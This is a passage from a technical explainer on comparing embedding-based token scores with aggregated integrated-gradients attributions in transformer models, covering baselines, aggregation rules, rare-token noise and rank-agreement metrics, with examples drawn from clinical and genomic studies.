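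Someone could test this explanation by adding masking to fine-tuning, as in earlier work that Madsen and colleagues point to. They would fine-tune BERTAgent's parent model twice on the same data, with and without random masks, and compare the mask and zero baselines on both versions. If training is the cause, the mask baseline should do about as well as the zero baseline in the version trained with masks. If it still does worse, the cause is probably something else, such as the way the test removes words.

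The results for the mean could depend on the model's inputs. BERTAgent adds position embeddings, which protect a path from zero against the normalisation problem, so the zero baseline was at little disadvantage there. Some health-record models lack this protection. Health records also mix diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests that occur at very uneven frequencies, and a usage mean keeps the path closer to the codes that were most common in training. Both points would favour the mean on health records, but they are guesses, and testing them would require comparing several baselines on models that differ only in these respects.

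An analyst should therefore choose a baseline that suits the model and check how much the conclusions depend on it. Neither the zero baseline from the agency study nor the mean baseline from the health-record study should be treated as a general rule.

### Reporting baseline sensitivity

Bau Lab advises researchers to report and justify their baseline. Readers also need to know whether another reasonable baseline would have changed the findings. The following procedure would test this with a few extra runs.

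1. State the comparison of interest and choose the main baseline before looking at any attributions. "Why is this patient's risk higher than average?" calls for real patients or a usage mean. "What does the recorded history add to an empty record?" calls for padding or a mask, if the model learned to treat it as empty.
2. List everything that stays fixed, including special tokens, positions, times and the attention mask. For a mean, say whether it weights tokens by use.
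3. Run the model on the baseline and report the output at several sequence lengths.
4. Choose at least two alternatives of different kinds, such as zero and a sample of real sequences. Two versions of padding would not be a serious test.
5. Keep the output the same throughout. When Kim and colleagues switched from probabilities to logits, their method's DiffID fell by 0.129 on average, nearly as much as the full range across baselines for IG.
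6. Report the completeness error for every baseline, and add points or change their spacing until it is small. Otherwise a numerical failure can look like sensitivity to the baseline.
7. For each important token, give the lowest and highest attribution and say whether the sign changes. Report how well the rankings agree as well.
8. If the report includes removal tests, repeat them with a replacement that differs from the baseline, so that no baseline gains an advantage from matching the test.

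For [film, great], the reasonable baselines are zero, the two means and the average over all 16 sequences. Across these, the attribution for "great" ranges from 0.481 to 0.881 and the attribution for "film" from −0.101 to 0.048. An analyst can report that "great" has a positive attribution and contributes more than "film". The sign for "film" depends on the baseline, so the analyst should report the range without concluding that the attribution is positive or negative.

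## How the two methods differ and how to compare them in the same units

The value score of "film" is zero regardless of the baseline, because computing it doesn't involve one. Integrated gradients gives a separate number for each occurrence of "film", so an analyst comparing the two methods has to combine these numbers into one score per token type. How the analyst combines them can determine which tokens look important.

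### What each method takes in and returns

| | Embedding analysis | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | The embedding table and, for value and selection scores, the vectors that the network multiplies it by | One sequence, a baseline and an output to explain |
| Depends on | The trained weights | The weights, the other tokens in the sequence and the baseline |
| Returns | Neighbours, maps or one score per token type | One attribution per token occurrence |

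*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) distinguishes global explanations, which are the same for all inputs, from local ones. Embedding analysis gives global explanations, and integrated gradients gives local ones. SLALOM's fitted scores are a slight exception to the table because they also depend on the short artificial sequences that the analyst runs through the network.

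### A word in a plain and a negated sentence

"Great" has a value score of +1 in both "a great film" and "not a great film". The four-word model can't represent negation, so suppose instead that the output is

F = g × (1 − 2n)

where g is 1 if "great" is present, n is 1 if "not" is present, and the baseline sets both to 0. The output is 1 for the plain sentence and −1 for the negated one.

In the plain sentence, n stays at 0, so the gradient with respect to g is 1 along the whole path and "great" gets an attribution of 1. In the negated sentence, g and n rise together from 0 to 1. When both equal α, the gradient with respect to g is 1 − 2α, which falls from 1 to −1 along the path and averages 0. The gradient with respect to n is −2α, which averages −1. "Great" therefore gets 0 and "not" gets −1.

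The model uses "great" even though the word's attribution is zero, since removing "great" would raise the output from −1 to 0. The attribution is zero because adding more of "great" raises the output in the first half of the path, where "not" is still weak, and lowers it by the same amount in the second half. With a baseline that keeps "not" and blanks out only "great", the attribution of "great" would be −1.

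### A strong embedding that attention ignores

"Superb" has a value score of 2, the highest in the four-word vocabulary, but with a zero baseline, its attribution in [film, superb] is only 0.238. If its selection score were −10 instead of −2, the attribution would fall to 0.00009 and the value score would still be 2. An analyst would also need the selection score to see that the model almost never uses the word.

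Integrated gradients can also attribute part of the output to a token that receives almost no attention. With the selection score at −10, "superb" receives 0.0006% of the attention in [superb, great], and deleting it would change the output by only 0.000006. Its attribution is still 0.067 out of a total of 1, about 11,000 times the effect of deleting it, because the two words receive equal attention at the start of the path.

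### A token too rare to train

Suppose the vocabulary also contains "sublime", which never appeared in training and still has its random starting embedding of (0.5, −0.4). Its value score is −0.4. In [film, sublime], it receives 62% of the attention, and its attribution from a zero baseline is −0.249.

Both methods score "sublime" as negative, and both describe the model correctly, since the word does lower the output. But the model learned nothing about the word, and a different random initialization could have made it positive. Comparing the two methods can't reveal this problem because both use the same row of the embedding table. To find it, the analyst has to count how often each token appeared in training.

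The problem is worse for a diagnosis code that is rare in all hospital records than for a word missing only from the labelled reviews, because the word still has its embedding from pretraining.

### Why an average still depends on the data

Averaging the attributions of every occurrence of "great" gives a single number for the token type, like an embedding score, but this number still depends on the reviews. The table below gives the mean attributions in the four-word model for three sets of reviews, all from a zero baseline. The six training reviews are those from the signed-frequency example, where each review pairs "film" with one other word.

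| Token type | Value score | One-word reviews | Six training reviews | All 16 two-word reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| great | 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.784 |
| awful | −1 | −1 | −0.881 | −0.860 |
| superb | 2 | 2 | 0.238 | 0.403 |

The mean for "superb" is twice the mean for "great" in one-word reviews but lower in the other two sets, even though the model's weights are the same throughout. More data wouldn't make the columns converge, because each mean depends on the contexts in which the word appears in that set of reviews.

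Averaging attributions removes the effect of context only if the model is additive, and Leemann and colleagues proved that a transformer can't be. Two albuterol codes with identical embeddings could therefore have different mean attributions if doctors used them for different kinds of patients.

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) makes the general objection that methods of this kind are designed to explain a single decision, and adds that aggregation requires heavy computation for every token in every document. However, comparing the methods by token type requires some form of aggregation, because the embedding table has one row for a code that may occur thousands of times in the test set.

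### Expressing both scores in logits

When the output is a logit, attributions are in logits too. In the four-word model, a value score is the number of logits that a token would contribute if it received all the attention. Multiplying it by the token's average attention weight puts it on the same scale. For the 16 two-word reviews, this gives

| Token type | Average attention | Value score × average attention | Mean attribution |
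|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |
| great | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.784 |
| awful | 0.716 | −0.716 | −0.860 |
| superb | 0.164 | 0.328 | 0.403 |

The last two columns are close and rank the words in the same order. They differ slightly because integrated gradients averages the attention along the path and also counts how each word reduces the attention on the other. The drawback of the conversion is that the score no longer depends only on the weights, because average attention also depends on the reviews.

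A 12-layer model has no single attention weight per token, so this conversion isn't possible. The scores can instead be compared by rank, or after dividing each set by its standard deviation. Both sets also have to treat signs the same way, so a value score should be compared with a signed mean, and an unsigned measure such as the norm with a mean of absolute values.

The attributions must also be comparable with each other. In their asthma model, Du and colleagues use a zero baseline for most tokens but not for demographic ones. Age, sex and race always come first in the input, and a zero vector in those positions inflated their attributions. The baseline for these tokens is instead the average embedding of the category, such as the average of "male", "female" and "unknown". This is a sensible fix, but the published ranking then mixes two kinds of comparison. The score for albuterol is measured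 against the same record with a blank in the drug's place, while the score for a patient's race is measured against an average over the race tokens.

### Four rules for combining occurrences

Suppose that a token type occurs n times, with attributions a₁ to aₙ. The simplest rules are

signed mean = (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n

mean absolute value = (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) / n

A third rule uses ranks instead of sizes:

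top-tenth share = (number of occurrences in the top tenth of their own sequence) / n

The fourth, homogeneity-weighted aggregation, is for models that predict several outcomes, or tasks. Let W(t) be the sum of the token's positive attributions for task t, and let p(t) be W(t) divided by the total over all tasks. The entropy of this distribution,

H = − sum over t of p(t) × log p(t)

is zero if the token matters for only one task and largest if it matters equally for all of them. The score for task t is

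W(t) × (1 − (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min))

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies in the vocabulary.

Three tokens with invented attributions show how much the choice matters. In this example, an attribution above 0.5 counts as in the top tenth of its sequence, and the sum of positive attributions is W(t) before entropy weighting.

| Token type | Attributions | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Sum of positives | Top-tenth share |
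|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose test | 0.8, 0.6, −0.6, −0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Albuterol | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rare diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The sum ranks the glucose test first and the rare diagnosis last. Three other rules rank the rare diagnosis first, and the signed mean ranks the glucose test last.

### When signs cancel

A token's signed mean can be zero either because the token never matters or because its large positive and negative scores cancel out. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes the same problem with averaging scores across attribution methods, and adds a penalty for features when the methods disagree about the sign.

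Taking absolute values prevents cancellation but gives noisy tokens high scores. If an irrelevant token's attributions vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, their mean absolute value is about 0.4, no matter how often the token occurs. This is higher than albuterol's 0.25, even though albuterol raises the prediction every time. Reporting both the signed mean and the mean absolute value would at least show which tokens have mixed signs.

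Finding out why the signs differ is even better. For example, high and low results on a laboratory test can have opposite effects but share a token. Du and colleagues split each test's results into low, moderate and high groups at the 30th and 70th percentiles before averaging. They also fitted a straight line to the attributions across the ten percentile bands and ranked the tests by its slope. In the asthma model, attributions for losing control of the disease rose with body mass index and fell with oxygen saturation.

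The slope can miss a test for which low and high results are both dangerous. If low and high results each had an attribution of 0.4 and moderate results had −0.4, the line would be nearly flat, but the three-way split would still show the pattern.

Du and colleagues warn that a test's attribution may partly reflect why a doctor ordered it, since hospitals order some panels mainly for inpatients. They trained another version of the model that saw which tests a patient had but not the results. Removing the results lowered the ROC-AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) for loss of asthma control only from 0.682 to 0.676, and the confidence intervals overlap. For predicting anaemia results in a second dataset, it fell from 0.910 to 0.787. The asthma slopes therefore describe test results that add little to the model's accuracy.

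### Why rare tokens rise to the top

A token's mean attribution is noisy when the token occurs only a few times, so rare tokens can land at the top or bottom of a ranking by chance. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant tokens occur once each, with attributions that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 3.2, and a common token with a true mean of 1 would rank below several of these tokens. If each irrelevant token occurred 100 times instead, its mean would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the highest mean would be about 0.32.

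Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues faced this problem in *Explaining care need assessment surveys* (2025), which used 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits in Germany. They trained a BERT-style model to predict the applicant's overall level of need and the level in each of six areas, such as mobility and cognitive skills. They added up the attributions within each word and averaged these sums over phrases of up to three words.

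The mean leaves out negative attributions because a phrase that counts against one outcome may count in favour of another. It is the sum of the positive attributions divided by their number, so a phrase with one attribution of 0.5 and 99 of −0.5 would score 0.5.

Under this rule, the top 20 phrases for each outcome occurred once on average. For cognitive skills, they included "panic attacks" and "more complex topic content". Both phrases come from the assessments, but Şerbetci and colleagues regard most such phrases as rare descriptions of common themes. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences didn't help, because the top phrases then occurred exactly that many times. We would expect this from the noise argument, since the phrases that barely meet the minimum are the noisiest ones left.

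Du and colleagues discount rare tokens gradually:

adjusted score = signed mean × max(0, 1 − k/n)

With k = 30, the adjusted score is zero for a token that occurs 30 times or fewer, half the mean at 60 occurrences and 90% of the mean at 300. The noise in a mean is proportional to 1/√n, so the noise in the adjusted score is largest at n = 3k, or 90 occurrences, where it is 38% of the noise that a plain cutoff would leave at 30 occurrences. The discount reduces the noise but doesn't remove it, so a table of results should still give n for every token.

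The top 30 tokens in the asthma ranking include several asthma diagnoses, albuterol and other inhalers, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Du and colleagues note that these tokens agree with known risk factors and with the top features of two simpler models, but they did not test whether the scores are faithful to the model. They also advise reading the separate albuterol codes together. The discount makes this more important, because splitting one drug among several codes reduces n for each code.

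### Adding up instead of averaging

With homogeneity-weighted aggregation, the top-ranked phrases in the care-need surveys were much more common. For cognitive skills, they now included "patchy", which occurred 6,442 times, and "short-term memory patchy", which occurred 3,974 times. Şerbetci and colleagues credit the weighting with capturing both rare and common phrases, but the method also replaces a mean with a sum. A sum grows with every positive attribution, so this change alone would favour common phrases. Separating the two effects would have required testing an unweighted sum.

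The entropy weighting instead favours phrases that are specific to one outcome. Take two tasks, with H_min = 0 and H_max = log 2. A phrase with positive attributions of 9 for cognition and 1 for mobility has a weight of 0.53, and so a score of 4.8 for cognition. A phrase with 10 for each has a weight of zero, although it contributes more to both predictions. This weighting is reasonable for finding out what distinguishes the areas of assessment, but it is a poor choice for comparison with value scores, which aren't reduced when a token affects several outcomes. In a model with a single output, every token has the same entropy and the weight is undefined.

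One of the study's authors labelled the top 20 phrases for each of the seven outcomes as correct, assigned to the wrong outcome, or irrelevant.

| Rule, with integrated gradients | Correct | Wrong outcome | Irrelevant | Average number of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of positive attributions | 83% | 13% | 4% | 1 |
| Homogeneity-weighted | 87% | 1% | 13% | 3,383 |

A second test gave a very different result. Şerbetci and colleagues removed tokens from 500 test texts in order of their aggregated score and measured how far the logit of the correct class fell. The homogeneity-weighted ranking from integrated gradients did about as well as a random ranking.

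The weighting alone probably isn't to blame, because it did slightly better than the mean when used with layer-wise relevance propagation. The integrated gradients scores may have been weak before they were aggregated, since the method came a distant second to layer-wise relevance propagation in a test that removed tokens according to each text's own attributions. In any case, the labelling measured whether a phrase made sense for an area of care, not whether the model relied on it.

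### Counting high ranks

Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, used the top-tenth share to analyze a one-layer transformer that predicts pancreatic cancer from the diagnoses and prescriptions of US veterans. They computed integrated gradients for the 1,000 patient histories in the training data with the highest predicted risk and the 1,000 with the lowest. For each code, they counted how often its attribution was in the top 10% for a history and divided that count by how often the code occurred.

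Dividing by a code's number of occurrences keeps it from ranking high just because it is common, but gives rare codes an advantage. If ranks were random, each occurrence would have a 10% chance of being in the top tenth, so about 100 of every 1,000 codes that occur once would get a share of 1. A common code that ranked in the top tenth in 60% of its occurrences would rank below all of them.

The published lists, however, begin mostly with diagnoses and drugs that are very common among older patients. The first three diagnoses are high blood pressure, diabetes and disorders of fat metabolism, followed by the less common acute pancreatitis, and the first three drugs are lisinopril, simvastatin and hydrochlorothiazide. One reason common codes lead the lists may be that Zheng and colleagues shortened the diagnosis codes to broad three-character categories and merged drugs with the same active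 ingredient, which leaves fewer rare codes. They mention no minimum count in describing the rule, so it is hard to say how much rarity affected the lists.

Ranking within each history also discards the size of the attributions. In a history with very low risk, every attribution could be close to zero or negative, but a tenth of the codes would still count as top-ranked. Zheng and colleagues also chose the 2,000 histories for their extreme predictions, because they expected moderate predictions to have less informative attributions, so the lists may not apply to most patients.

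Metformin ranks fifth among the drugs, although earlier research links it to a lower risk of pancreatic cancer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such drugs are markers of an underlying illness, in this case diabetes. They also caution that integrated gradients measures each code's influence in the context of the others, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of any single code. Aggregation can't remove this limitation because every attribution in the count already has it.

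### life2vec: one table for every prediction

A single study can also use the two methods for different purposes. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer called life2vec on Danish records of jobs, income, residence and hospital diagnoses from 2008 to 2015. One version predicts whether a person will die within the next four years, and another predicts answers to a personality questionnaire.

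The embedding table shows how the model organises these events. It has 100 tokens for income, one per percentile, and the model had to learn their order from the data. After training, the nearest neighbours of the 59th percentile were the 58th and the 60th. The token for having a heart implant was close to those for heart failure and other heart diseases, even though the official classification puts them in different chapters.

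Savcisens and colleagues tested whether this structure was an accident of training. They trained three models from different random starts on different subsets of the data and compared the distances between all pairs of tokens. The distances were significantly correlated between every pair of trained models (p ≈ 0.0003), but not between a trained model and random embeddings (p ≈ 0.76). Rare tokens can also distort an embedding space by creating hubs, which are tokens close to an unusually large number of others. The researchers checked for hubs and found none.

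Even a stable embedding table doesn't show which events matter for predicting death. Fine-tuning changed the embeddings of only three special tokens, so the mortality and personality models have the same embedding for every job and diagnosis. Any difference in how they use those events must come from later layers, which nearest neighbours and maps of the table don't cover.

For individual people, life2vec uses SmoothGrad, a gradient method, rather than integrated gradients. It averages gradient-based scores over several noisy samples and takes the L2 norm for each token. It has no baseline, and its scores don't add up to the prediction. In one example, the model assigned a 23% probability of early death to a person who survived. Sick leave raised the probability, while an outpatient visit and a job in manufacturing lowered it. An L2 norm can't be negative, so the direction of these effects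 must come from a step that isn't in the published formula.

Savcisens and colleagues don't average gradient scores because they consider them unreliable for describing the model's behaviour across the population. Instead, they use concept activation vectors, which work on the vector that summarises a whole life. To study a concept such as a mental-health diagnosis, they train a linear classifier to separate the summaries of 3,000 people who have it from those of 5,000 who don't. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. To measure the model's sensitivity to the concept, they take the dot product of this direction with the gradient of the output and average it over 10,000 other people.

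High income and managerial jobs moved predictions towards survival, while being male or having a mental-health diagnosis moved them towards death. This measure resembles a value score, but it applies after the network has mixed in the context. A concept direction can also pick up anything else that distinguishes the two groups. Managers tend to earn more than other people, for example, so the direction for managerial jobs probably includes some of the effect of income.

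### From top-ranked tokens to their neighbours

Ho, Baeck-Hubloux and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing highly conserved fragments in 3′UTRs via statistical and transfer learning approaches*, used the two methods one after the other. A 3′UTR is the part of a messenger RNA that comes after the instructions for the protein. Most of it varies freely between species, but some fragments of 50 or more letters are at least 90% identical across several mammals. Ho and colleagues fine-tuned GROVER, a DNA model with about 600 tokens of 1 to 16 letters, to distinguish these conserved fragments from other 3′UTR sequences. The fine-tuned model's precision and recall on held-out sequences were both 0.75.

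They trained the model ten times, computed each token's mean attribution in each run, and ranked the tokens by the median of the ten means. The median keeps one unusual run from deciding the ranking. They then took the top 15 tokens and looked up the five nearest neighbours of each in the embedding table. After removing overlaps, they had 64 tokens, which fell into six clusters. The largest cluster held tokens rich in the letter T, and others held tokens rich in A, G or C.

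A fragment's neighbours in the embedding table can show variations on a pattern. If TTTATT has a high attribution, its neighbours are natural candidates for the same role, even if they are too rare to have reliable attributions of their own. But neighbours can have different effects, as "great" and "awful" show. Nearness is an even less reliable sign of similar effect here, because fine-tuning changed only the attention and other dense layers. The embedding table still reflects GROVER's pretraining, which had nothing to do with conserved fragments.

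Ho and colleagues also tested how often each of the 64 tokens appeared in the two kinds of sequence. Of the 22 with a significant difference, 12 were more common in conserved fragments and 10 were more common in the others. The tokens more common in conserved fragments were mostly rich in T and A, which agrees with a separate count of letter pairs that didn't involve the model. The other 10 were mostly rich in C and G, and included CCC, the token with the most significant difference.

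This casts doubt on their conclusion that all six clusters are patterns of conserved fragments. The neighbour search may have added tokens with the opposite effect, or some of the top 15 tokens may be more typical of ordinary sequences. Ho and colleagues had already computed an attribution for every token in the vocabulary, so they could have checked the sign of each neighbour's score before adding it to a cluster.

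## Measuring how far the two rankings agree

To compare the two methods across a vocabulary, an analyst needs two lists of token types, one ordered by an embedding score and the other by aggregated attribution. The analyst has many choices to make, such as which score to use, which sequences to run and how many top tokens to count. Making those choices after seeing the results usually allows an analyst to find some agreement, so most of the procedure consists of making them beforehand.

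### The comparison step by step

1. Fix the class and the output. With two classes, both methods should describe the same logit. With more, IG should explain the difference between two logits, and the value score should use the difference between the two class directions. Otherwise, a token that raises both logits could have a large attribution and a value score near zero.
2. Choose the embedding score before computing any attributions. An analyst who tries four unrelated scores has a 19% chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test by luck.
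3. Aggregate IG on held-out sequences. Du and colleagues do this by computing attributions for every token of every patient in the test set. Training sequences would favour agreement, because the embeddings have already adapted to chance patterns in them. If the embedding score is a value score, use the signed mean.
4. Restrict both rankings to the same token types. Drop special tokens, any type that the baseline uses, and types that are rare in either the training or the held-out data. Wu and colleagues set their limit at 50 occurrences. If several codes stand for one drug, merge them in both rankings or in neither.
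5. Compare the rankings with one metric for the top of the list and one for the whole list, and give the chance level for each.
6. Repeat the comparison with other baselines and with models trained from other random seeds.

The last step should vary one thing at a time. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, did this for SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution over many combinations of the other features. They explained the same trained model five times with different background samples, which serve as baselines. Then they kept the explanation settings fixed and retrained the model with different seeds. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, and background sampling caused more on large ones.

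Repeated runs also show how much agreement is possible. Suppose an analyst splits the held-out sequences in half, and the IG rankings from the two halves correlate at 0.64. Even an embedding score that perfectly matched the true average attributions would correlate at only about √0.64 = 0.8 with either half's ranking, so a result of 0.7 would be close to the limit.

### Overlap at the top of the list

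Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed several of the usual metrics in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When asked what counts as disagreement, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 different signs and 18 a different order among the top features. Because 24 of the 25 said that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, the metrics use only ranks and signs.

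Let A and B be the sets of the k highest-ranked tokens in the two lists. Then

top-k overlap = (number of tokens in both A and B) / k

Jaccard similarity = (number in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

Krishna and colleagues call the overlap "feature agreement". Their rank agreement counts only shared tokens that have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign in both. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

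Take eight tokens, which the two methods rank as follows:

| Token | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by embedding score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank by aggregated IG | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Both methods put a, b and c in the top three, so the top-3 overlap and the Jaccard similarity are both 1. Rank agreement is 1/3 because, of the three, only c has the same position in both lists. With k = 4, the overlap falls to 3/4 and the Jaccard similarity to 3/5. The Jaccard similarity always equals o/(2 − o), where o is the overlap, so reporting it alongside the overlap adds no information.

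The overlap depends heavily on k. In the example it is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, so an analyst could choose the k that suits their argument. Two random orderings of eight tokens overlap completely for at least one k between 1 and 7 about 28% of the time.

Overlap is also high by chance when k is close to the number of features. On a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two sets of five out of seven must share at least three features, so the overlap can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings average 0.71. Rank agreement, by contrast, can be low even when two rankings agree more than chance would predict. For a recurrent network that classified news, they compared the top 11 words of texts averaging about 44 words. Most pairs of methods had rank agreement below 0.1, but random orderings of 44 words would average only 0.023.

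Any fixed k can also separate tokens with almost equal scores. For single sentences, *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) chooses k by counting the peaks in each method's scores. A peak is a token that scores above both its neighbours and the sentence's average. This raised IG's agreement with other methods on DistilBERT. Tokens in a vocabulary have no neighbouring positions, but an analyst can instead choose k at a gap in each sorted list's scores before comparing the two lists.

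Sign agreement is hard to interpret when most scores have the same sign. If 90% of the tokens are positive in each list, two unrelated lists will agree on the sign of 82% of tokens. Sign agreement also depends on the baseline for tokens like "film", whose attribution in [film, great] was negative with one mean embedding as the baseline and positive with the other.

### Correlation across the whole list

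Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between a token's two ranks. For n tokens without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

In the example, the squared differences are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1. They sum to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/504 = 0.881.

Kendall's correlation compares tokens in pairs:

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Eight tokens form 28 pairs. The methods disagree about the order of four of them (a and b, d and e, f and g, f and h), so Kendall's correlation is (24 − 4)/28 = 0.714, which means that the methods agree on the order of 86% of the pairs. This value is lower than Spearman's correlation for the same two lists, so a Kendall correlation from one study can't be compared directly with a Spearman correlation from another.

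Both formulas give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. In the example, the three lowest tokens contribute 6 of the 10 in the sum of squared differences. In a real vocabulary, most tokens matter little to the prediction, and their order is largely noise. When Wu and colleagues trained their model on artificial data, the irrelevant tokens' scores were scattered around zero. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a related problem with IG on two language models. The correlation between a token's attribution and the effect of ablating it was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most attributions were small and therefore more affected by noise.

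The choice between signed and absolute scores can also change the result. Over all 16 two-word reviews in the four-word model, the signed value scores and the signed mean attributions have a Spearman correlation of 0.8. With absolute values, the correlation falls to 0.32. "Awful" is last in both signed rankings, but by absolute size it comes first in the attributions and ties for second in the value scores.

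Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top without choosing a single k. It averages the top-k overlap over all values of k, with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step. The version that Hwang and colleagues use for two complete lists of n tokens is

RBO = (1 − p) × (sum for k = 1 to n of p^(k−1) × top-k overlap) + pⁿ

They set p to 1 − 1/n, which is 7/8 for eight tokens and gives 0.835 in the example. With p = 1/2, the same two lists score 0.481, because the first position carries half the weight and the methods put different tokens there. An RBO score is therefore hard to interpret without p. Zero also doesn't represent chance agreement, as the averages for random orderings show.

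| Metric | Example | Average for random orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 0.375 |
| Top-3 Jaccard similarity | 1 | 0.259 |
| Top-3 rank agreement | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.881 | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.714 | 0 |
| RBO with p = 7/8 | 0.835 | 0.656 |

An RBO of 0.65 here is slightly below the average for random orderings, although it might sound like moderate agreement. Even for long lists with p = 1 − 1/n, that average is still about 0.63.

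### Building a chance level by shuffling

The simplest way to estimate chance agreement is to keep the embedding scores in place, shuffle the aggregated attributions among the token types and recompute the metric. If b of N shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Eight tokens have only 40,320 orderings, so counting them gives the exact probability of reaching each score by chance. A top-3 overlap of 1 occurs in 720 orderings, or one in 56. A Kendall correlation of at least 0.714 occurs in one ordering out of 141, and a Spearman correlation of at least 0.881 in one out of 276. The agreement in the example is therefore unlikely to be luck, provided that the analyst chose k = 3 in advance.

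Real attributions sometimes fail this kind of test. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) compared attribution methods with a baseline that picked tokens pseudo-randomly. When the methods chose their top tokens by counting peaks above the average score, IG's agreement with the other methods did not beat the baseline. IG selected about seven tokens per text, which also raised the random agreement. Under another threshold, which ignored negative peaks, every method beat the baseline.

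Hwang and colleagues use a different reference, the Mallows model. It starts from one shared ordering and generates noisy copies, in which an ordering becomes less likely with each pair it reverses. Shuffling only tests whether two lists are related at all. When they clearly are, the Mallows model is more useful because it shows how much noise around a common ordering would produce the observed disagreement.

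Shuffling can also set the chance level too low, because it treats the lists as unrelated even though both come from the same embedding table. A debate about images shows how a shared component can create a correlation. Researchers had found that IG's attributions for handwritten digits hardly changed when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced this to two choices in the analysis.

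Including black pixels and taking absolute values both raised the Spearman correlation between the networks' attributions. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, so with a black baseline most of the attributions are zero in any network. Two lists of random positive numbers that share zeros in half their positions have a Spearman correlation above 0.8. Absolute values matter because IG multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, which is the same in both networks. Even without the black pixels, the absolute attributions of two random networks had an average correlation of 0.424. With signs kept, the correlation between the trained network and a random one fell to zero.

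Both problems can arise in a vocabulary. Token types that never occur in the held-out data would all have an aggregated attribution of zero. A discount for rare tokens, like the one Du and colleagues apply to attributions, would create many more shared zeros if the analyst applied it to both lists. Dropping those types solves this. The distance problem affects unsigned scores. A long embedding tends to have a large dot product with any direction, and with a zero baseline, IG multiplies the gradient by that same embedding. The analyst can measure this effect by replacing the class direction with random directions of the same length and recomputing the agreement. The real class direction should produce clearly higher agreement than the random ones.

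### Controlling for token frequency

Token frequency also affects both the embeddings and the aggregated attributions, so the two lists could agree just because common tokens come first in both.

One remedy is to shuffle only among token types of similar frequency. Suppose a vocabulary has 20,000 types, both top-20 lists come entirely from the 200 most common ones, and the lists share two tokens. An ordinary shuffle would give an average of 0.02 shared tokens, so two looks like a hundred times the chance level. Shuffling within the 200 common types gives an average of two, so the lists agree no more than frequency alone would predict.

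For a whole list, a partial correlation does a similar job. If r is the correlation between the two scores, and s and t are their correlations with frequency, it is

(r − s × t) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²))

With r = 0.5 and s = t = 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.02. This formula accounts only for a straight-line relation between ranks, whereas shuffling within narrow bands also accounts for curved ones.

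A token's total count is a nuisance variable, but under Wu and colleagues' theory, its value score should reflect its balance between positive and negative examples. Controlling for both would test the stricter claim that the two methods agree about something the model learned beyond the label counts. Reporting the correlation before and after each adjustment lets readers assess this claim separately from the weaker one, that the methods agree beyond total count.

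### Comparing methods that differ by design

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that many reported disagreements between methods are not evidence about the model. They consider a disagreement informative only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, and a way of altering inputs. Before calling a disagreement real, they would check that both methods explain the same output with the same units, such as words or word fragments. They would then compare the baselines and definitions of absence, and measure each method's numerical error against a run that uses more computation.

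Applied strictly, the rule would make the comparison in this section pointless, because an embedding score has no baseline or path. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCIR* that importance scores measuring different quantities need not rank features in the same order. So a low correlation between value scores and aggregated IG is not by itself evidence that either is wrong.

In the four-word model, a word's value score equals its IG attribution in a one-word review, measured from a zero baseline. The analyst can therefore still apply the rule by running IG on one-token sequences in the full model, which splits the comparison into two parts.

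The first comparison is between the value scores and the one-token attributions. They are identical in the one-layer model, so any difference in a deep transformer shows that the class direction doesn't capture what the later layers do with the embedding. The second comparison is between the one-token attributions and the aggregated attributions from real sequences. Both use the same output, baseline and type of path, as the rule requires, so any difference beyond numerical error comes from the surrounding tokens. This comparison is less exact in BERT, because even a one-word input includes special tokens and is much shorter than most training texts.

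### PCA, attention rollout and gradient attributions

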